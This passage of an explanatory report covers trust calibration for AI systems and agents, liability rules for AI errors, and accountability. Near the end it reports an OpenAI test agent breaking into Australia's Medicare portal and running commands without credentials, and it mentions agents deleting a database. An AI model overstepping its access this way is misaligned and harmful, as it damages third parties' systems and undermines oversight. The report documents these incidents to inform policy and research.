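People may trust a system more when its makers are open about its faults, but the group warned about the system's limitations also received more information of every kind than the group without examples. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the same kinds of examples without the warning, so the warning itself may have had little effect in either direction.

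Higher trust is better calibrated only if trust was too low before. Ventura and colleagues compared the trust ratings with six measures of the classifier's performance. The limitation group differed significantly from the group without examples on only three of them, so whether disclosure improves calibration depends on the performance measure used.

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than the introduction did. Participants saw different sets of cases, and these sets explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between trust and performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. Part of the 31% results from how the gap is calculated. If everyone gave a rating of 70 whatever they saw, people whose set was 70% correct would be perfectly calibrated and those whose set was 90% correct would be 20 points off, so the sets would explain all of the variation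 even though nobody had learned anything. The effects on the trust ratings themselves were small and similar in size, with the sets explaining 6.4% of the variation and the introductions adding 5.4%.

Participants in this study did not have to act on a prediction, so the study does not show whether disclosure changes reliance. A participant who rated a prediction at 73 might still have gone to a doctor.

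### Warning only the people who need it

A permanent warning gives careful and careless users the same message, and both can learn to ignore it. An adaptive cue appears only when the system infers from a user's behaviour that they are relying on it too much. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) introduced this approach with a simulated drone that looked for potholes.

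At each checkpoint along a route, participants chose between the drone's automatic inspection and examining a photo of the road themselves. In good weather the automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began, and the automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drop throughout. The instructions listed manual inspection as about 75% accurate, and participants who inspected by hand in the storm were right 86% of the time.

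The system inferred overtrust from participants' choices, without asking them about trust. It counted a choice as a sign of overtrust if the participant picked the automatic inspection when a person would do better (*s* > *p* in the terms of the delegation threshold). If the participant had also done this at one of the previous two checkpoints, the system gave a cue. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or a speech balloon with the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

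| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, poor visibility and the indicator. Only the written message produced significantly more manual inspection than no cue. Okamura and Yamada think it worked best because it referred to the choice the person was making, whereas a red triangle only signals that something is wrong.

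The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but they are about as large as the change in behaviour should produce. People who inspect 22% of checkpoints by hand at 86% accuracy, and leave the rest to a drone that is right half the time, should be right 58% of the time overall. Inspecting 63% by hand should raise that to 73%. The experiment probably had too few people to confirm a difference of this size, because only 116 of the 194 participants inspected enough checkpoints in time. The others had steered the drone away from the route.

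The method requires knowing how well the system and the person would each do the task. The researchers could set the drone's accuracy themselves, but nobody has such a figure for an agent that is about to reply to a particular email. The rule also counts handing over a task as a mistake whenever the person would do it better, even though doing so can be worthwhile because it saves effort. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying the person's success rate by a factor that reflects how much that person wants to do the task. With a factor of 0.5, the person's 86% success rate becomes 43%, and choosing the drone in the storm no longer counts as overtrust.

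### CRiDiT and its faults

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to build a more general version of this idea into a chatbot. Their test bed keeps two running scores between 0 and 1, one for how trustworthy the system is and one for how much the user trusts it. The trust score depends mainly on whether the user accepts each answer and partly on the user's ratings. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a set amount, the test bed warns the user to verify the output. If trust falls short by more than that amount, it tells the user that the system generally performs well and that they can rely on it.

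Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. Hidden human observers introduced flaws into some answers and had others corrected or explained. They also entered the evidence that changed the system's score, so the test bed did not detect its own errors.

The warning alone had little effect. On 21 of the 26 occasions when it appeared by itself for overtrust, the user's trust score did not change. Trust also stayed the same after 16 of 25 drops in the system's score. Ding and colleagues report three faults in their own design:

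- **A misleading starting point.** The system's score began at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, which says little about how well it handles a legal file. Every session therefore began with the user classed as too distrustful, before the chatbot had answered anything.
- **Thresholds that ignored risk in practice.** Riskier tasks were supposed to trigger a response sooner, but they did not. The thresholds were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, while one flaw could move the system's score by about 0.2, enough to cross any of them. This may be part of the reason.
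- **The wrong remedy for overtrust.** The design called for explanations, but these closed the gap between the scores less reliably than corrections, which narrowed it in all six cases of overtrust.

The third result is hard to interpret because observers recorded every correction as good evidence, which raised the system's score. The gap between the two scores could therefore narrow even if the user became no more careful. The user's trust rose in three of the six cases. Explanations that only added background were meant to lower trust in cases of overtrust, but they raised it in three of four. There were very few cases, but they suggest that fixing an answer and correcting a user's trust are different tasks, and that measuring the gap alone does not distinguish them.

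Ding and colleagues trace the first two faults to the decision to compare two estimated numbers. They recommend that a future version work directly on the evidence. For a legal answer, it might point out that a citation is missing instead of reporting that the user's trust is 0.15 too high.

### From advice to action

Of these remedies, only plans and step-by-step approval were tested on a language-model agent that takes actions, and those actions were simulated. The drone software also acted, carrying out inspections that people handed over to it, but it was not a language model and its mistakes damaged nothing. Confidence labels, disclosure of limitations and CRiDiT's warnings were tested only on systems that give advice.

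The results for advice may not apply to agents. In the puzzle experiment, people had worked out their own answer before they saw the recommendation, so they could use that answer when the recommendation's confidence was low. Someone who asks an agent to compare forty invoices usually has no answer of her own, and getting one would mean doing the comparison herself.

Timing also matters more for agents than for recommendations, because a label on a recommendation appears before anyone acts on it. The drone's cue appeared just after the participant had chosen the automatic inspection, and only if they had made a similar choice shortly before. This works for a long series of inspections, where the participant can choose better next time. If an agent gave the same kind of warning to a user who let it send emails unread, the warning would come in time for the next email but not for those already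 sent. For irreversible actions, the cue would have to appear before the action, and the agent would have to wait for the user's response, which would make the cue a less frequent permission prompt.

### Should trust be the target at all?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026) objects to calibrated trust as a goal on the grounds, stated in its title, that trust hinders bidirectional alignment. In bidirectional alignment, AI systems adapt to what people want while people learn to understand and direct the systems.

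Well-calibrated trust could plausibly reduce how much a user and an agent learn about each other. Trust takes the place of supervision, as Lee and See observed, so a user who trusts an agent for good reasons checks less of its work. Suppose an agent files 95% of messages correctly. A user who checks all 1,000 messages will find about 50 mistakes and can use them to give the agent better instructions. A user who knows the success rate and checks only 50 messages will find two or three. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she learns less about the agent and gives it less feedback to adapt to. If her wishes change, she may also take longer to notice that the agent is still following the old ones.

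A useful attitude and a useless one can also get the same calibration score. In the plan experiment, someone who distrusted all six original plans would have scored 50%, the same as someone who trusted them all. But the distrustful person would have had a reason to look for the missing currency sale. He and colleagues also cite earlier research that found calibrating trust was not enough by itself to improve decisions made with AI.

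People cannot check everything an agent does, and calibrated trust helps them decide where to look. If an agent is filing 1,000 messages, a user who doesn't trust it at all must either read them all or file them herself. A user who knows that it files newsletters well and invoices badly can spend her time on the invoices, where she will find more of the mistakes worth correcting.

To stay calibrated, a user also has to do some checking, because an agent's reliability can change. If its error rate rises from 5% to 20%, a user who checks 50 messages at random will find about ten mistakes instead of two or three, which should be enough to alert her. A user with calibrated trust can therefore still learn from the agent's mistakes, as long as she keeps sampling. The reply concedes that calibrated trust is not enough if the user never looks at the work again.

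## Who answers for an agent's errors, and what that does to trust

Even a user who regularly checks samples of an agent's work will miss some errors, and someone then has to explain them, fix them or pay for the damage. In the best-known ruling on who is responsible, the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who lost money by believing what its chatbot had written.

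### The refund that Air Canada's chatbot promised

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for the two flights and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. The airline refused, although a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

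Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

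The airline also pointed out that the linked page was correct. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to know which parts of a website are accurate, and shouldn't have to check one against another. He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Rivers found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because the answer came from Air Canada's own website. Rivers had no evidence of how often the chatbot was right, since the airline gave him no information about how it worked.

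### Why the ruling settles little about agents

The Moffatt ruling is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considered it an incremental step from earlier law on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also made a weak case, relying on contract terms it never supplied, so the ruling doesn't show whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

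Negligent misrepresentation, the ground on which Moffatt won, is also a poor fit for agents. It requires a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, and a loss from reasonably relying on it. If Moffatt's own agent had instead booked a flight for the wrong day, the loss would have come from an action, and there might have been no misleading statement. The outcome would probably depend on what Moffatt had authorised and what the agent's developer had promised.

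The right defendant could also be harder to identify. Air Canada ran the website and sold the tickets, but an agent may combine one company's software with another's model and a third's booking service, and the user may have chosen the combination.

### California removes one excuse

California has since barred a defence similar to the one Rivers read into Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it is broad enough to include both chatbots and agents.

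The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. A claimant must still show a reason for liability, such as carelessness. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or offer evidence of comparative fault, meaning someone else's share of the blame. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists a federation of labour unions among the bill's supporters, and the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

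A user who approved a harmful action can still sue, but the developer can argue that the approval was careless. If a court put the loss at $10,000 and the user's share of the blame at 40%, she would receive $6,000. She could respond to the developer's argument by saying that her approval was a weak safeguard anyway, since testers of Claude Code approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Because the wording includes "used", users are also exposed to claims from other people. If someone's agent sends a client's confidential file to a competitor, the client can sue that person, who cannot argue in defense that the agent acted on its own.

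### What the European directive covers

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for certain damage from defective products, including software, without requiring claimants to prove carelessness. It applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Since developers update agents often, some existing agents could come under the directive this way.

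A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A company that advertises an agent as safe to run unsupervised may therefore face a stricter standard than one that tells users to supervise every step.

Only individuals can claim, and only for some kinds of loss. The table assumes that the claimant can show a defect.

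| Agent's error | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently deletes family photographs | Yes | The data is private |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No | The data is professional |
| Books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong date | No | The loss is purely financial |
| Mismanages a home heating system and floods the house | Yes | The error damages private property |

The directive would not have helped Lemkin because his database served his business. Yue's deleted emails might have qualified if they were private and she could not recover them. But the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw.

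It can be hard to prove that an agent was defective when the developer holds the records. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer doesn't, the court presumes the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that one is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

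If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This matters for agents because many come from American companies.

A user who approved the action keeps her claim, and no contract term can take it away. But a court may reduce her compensation, or refuse it, if her own fault contributed to the damage. The directive does not specify whether hurried approval counts as fault. She could argue that hurried approval is a foreseeable way to use an agent that sends dozens of requests an hour, especially if the developer's own research shows that users rarely catch dangerous ones.

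### A duty to make supervision possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble what Passi and Singh recommend for agents in general.

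The duties are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 will not cover most personal agents, because sorting an inbox or buying groceries is not normally a high-risk use.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act could strengthen a claim under the Product Liability Directive, though it doesn't itself give a user who approved a harmful action any right to compensation. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A person harmed by a high-risk system could argue that its poor oversight controls breached such a requirement.

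Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. A recruiter may know that people tend to follow a system's recommendations and still be unable to tell which ones are wrong.

### Trusting the company behind the agent

These rules mostly concern what happens after an error, but they could also affect how much people trust an agent beforehand. Some evidence suggests that accountable companies earn more trust. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (2025) compared five influences on trust in companies that produce AI. Transparency and benevolence mattered most. People viewed a company more favourably if it explained its technology clearly and showed accountability to society by seeking public feedback and acting on it. Following national or international standards also helped.

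Technical performance and data quality had less influence, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited use. That assumption is risky for an agent with access to someone's email. If a company becomes more open, people may trust its agent more even though it makes as many mistakes as before.

Accountability in this study meant listening to the public, which a company can do without paying for any errors. The results therefore don't show that legal liability raises trust.

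Liability could still be a good reason for trust if it is evidence of reliability. Suppose each error loses a user $200 and the developer promises to refund it. Over 100 jobs, an agent that fails 10% of the time costs its developer $2,000 in refunds, and one that fails 1% of the time costs $200. The promise costs the developer of the better agent less, so a voluntary guarantee is some evidence of quality. A legal duty that applies to every developer is weaker evidence about any particular agent, though it gives all of them a reason to reduce errors.

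A user may also rely on an agent only because someone else will pay for its errors, so if reliance rose after a change in the law, that would not prove that users trust agents more.

### When protection makes checking pointless

Compensation, like a cancellation window, reduces the user's loss from an error without making errors rarer. With compensation, however, the loss still occurs and someone else bears it.

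The table shows the user's average gain per email if the developer pays part of the loss from a bad email. It uses the earlier example of an agent that gets 90% of emails right. A good email gains the user 10, a bad one loses them 190, and reading a draft costs 2 and catches 80% of the bad ones.

| Share of loss the developer pays | User's loss from a bad email | Sending unseen | Reading first |
|---|---|---|---|
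| None | 190 | −10.00 | 3.20 |
| 75% | 47.50 | 4.25 | 6.05 |
| 90% | 19 | 7.10 | 6.62 |

When the developer pays 75% of the loss, sending emails unseen becomes worthwhile for her, but reading them first is still better. At 90%, she bears too little of the loss for reading to be worth the effort. Her choice is rational, and her estimate of the agent's reliability may be accurate. Yet each unseen email loses her and the developer a combined 10 on average, including the 17.10 the developer pays.

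In this example, she has a reason to keep reading as long as she bears more than about 13% of the loss. Another solution is to make compensation depend on care. If the developer paid 90% of the loss when she had read the draft and 50% when she had not, she would on average lose 0.50 by sending it unread and gain 6.62 by reading it. Comparative fault could have a similar effect.

But this works only if a court can tell whether the user was careful, which it can't do from the log of a permission prompt. She must also be able to recognise a bad action. If she read the emails and caught none of the bad ones, making her pay for them would only discourage her from using the agent. That may be the right outcome for a bad agent, but it wouldn't improve her checking.

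### Making the user answer for the result

People can also feel accountable without any money at stake, for instance when they have to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants fly a simulated aircraft with help from an automated aid. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission.

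Holding people accountable for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not bring the same benefit. Judging programmers by how much code they deliver with an agent is therefore unlikely to make them read the agent's commands more carefully.

The result may not extend to experienced operators. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in an earlier simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots check, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Professionals may also already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them, which would leave little room for improvement.

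A review by Lerner and Tetlock, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that accountability encourages careful thought only when people know before they decide that they will have to explain how they reached the decision, and expect a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Liability for an agent's errors often doesn't meet these conditions. Many users won't think about liability when they approve a command, and claims usually arise from a bad outcome, however careful the user was.

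Participants in the flight experiments could also compare the aid with their instruments. A user who sees a one-line command and cannot inspect the script behind it has nothing to compare it with. Accountability might make her refuse more commands, both good and bad, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

### Blaming the nearest human

Elish's 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones" explains why making users answer for an agent's errors can be unfair. She argues that a human operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside.

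One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish objects to explanations that consider only those mistakes. Automation had left the pilots with less practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when flying was hardest. An investigation that concentrates on the human error may leave in place the design that made it more likely.

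Permission prompts can expose users to the same kind of blame, because the log records their approval. AB 316 could increase this risk. It stops developers from blaming the AI but still lets them argue comparative fault, which gives them more reason to blame the user.

However, users control some important decisions. A user who connects an agent to her only copy of ten years of records, turns off the prompts and makes no backup has created much of the risk, and could have reduced it more easily than the developer could. If she bore none of the loss, she would have less reason to be careful next time. The flight-simulator experiment also suggests that holding people accountable for accuracy can make them check better.

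Both arguments are compatible with holding each party responsible for what it controls. It would be reasonable to hold a user responsible for the access she grants and for ignoring a clear warning, and the developer responsible for a harmful command that a careful person could not have recognised from the prompt. Some cases would still be difficult. Lemkin gave clear written orders but did not know that the development and live versions of his app shared a database. A court might blame him for not reading the documentation, or blame Replit for a design that few users would expect.

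### People who never chose the agent

An agent can harm people who never used it. They gave it no instructions, saw no permission prompts and had no chance to decide how far to trust it.

The success rate at which delegating becomes worthwhile for a user doesn't account for losses to other people. Suppose the user gains 10 from a correct result, while an error makes her lose 10 and a stranger lose 180. She should delegate if the agent succeeds more than 50% of the time, but counting the stranger's loss raises the threshold to 95%. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a user with perfectly calibrated trust who thinks only of herself will use it, even though she and the stranger together will lose on average. Making her or the developer pay for the stranger's loss would correct this.

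In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research public spending on medicine during an internal test. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages released on 23 November. The agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

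The harm seems to have been slight. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. A government briefing in September also reported no such evidence and rated the impact as low. The agent did access some information, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

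### How the breach came to light

According to the released documents, the breach happened early on 19 June, Australian Eastern time. The government had given the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it.

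OpenAI emailed its notice to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email, so the government's procedures also contributed to the delay.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. At a later parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before notifying anyone.

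The hearing also showed that the problem was wider. Ministers first described the agent's contact with three other government websites as normal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state websites. The company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

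### Accountability without a claim

None of the rules described earlier would help the Australian public much. The EU directive does not apply in Australia, and the types of damage it lists would not include this breach anyway. If Services Australia sued in California, AB 316 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but the agency would still have to prove a loss, most obviously the cost of investigating and securing the portal.

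Criminal law has not settled who is responsible. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also says that the agent broke no current law, but the police explanation doesn't establish that. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges for this reason, he did not answer directly.

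In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident, though it has not published the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to stop it. The offence would go further than AB 316, which only removes a defence.

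Penalties can also discourage disclosure, because a company that expects punishment for every breach it reports has less reason to search billions of old runs for breaches nobody else has noticed. The government apparently intends to address this, since companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics.

The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge they can currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of a breach. The government plans to introduce legislation to mandate breach reporting in 2027. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging how often agents enter systems without permission. Anthropic told the parliamentary hearing that it had found no incidents involving Australian government websites, but how reassuring that is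 depends on how thoroughly the company looked.
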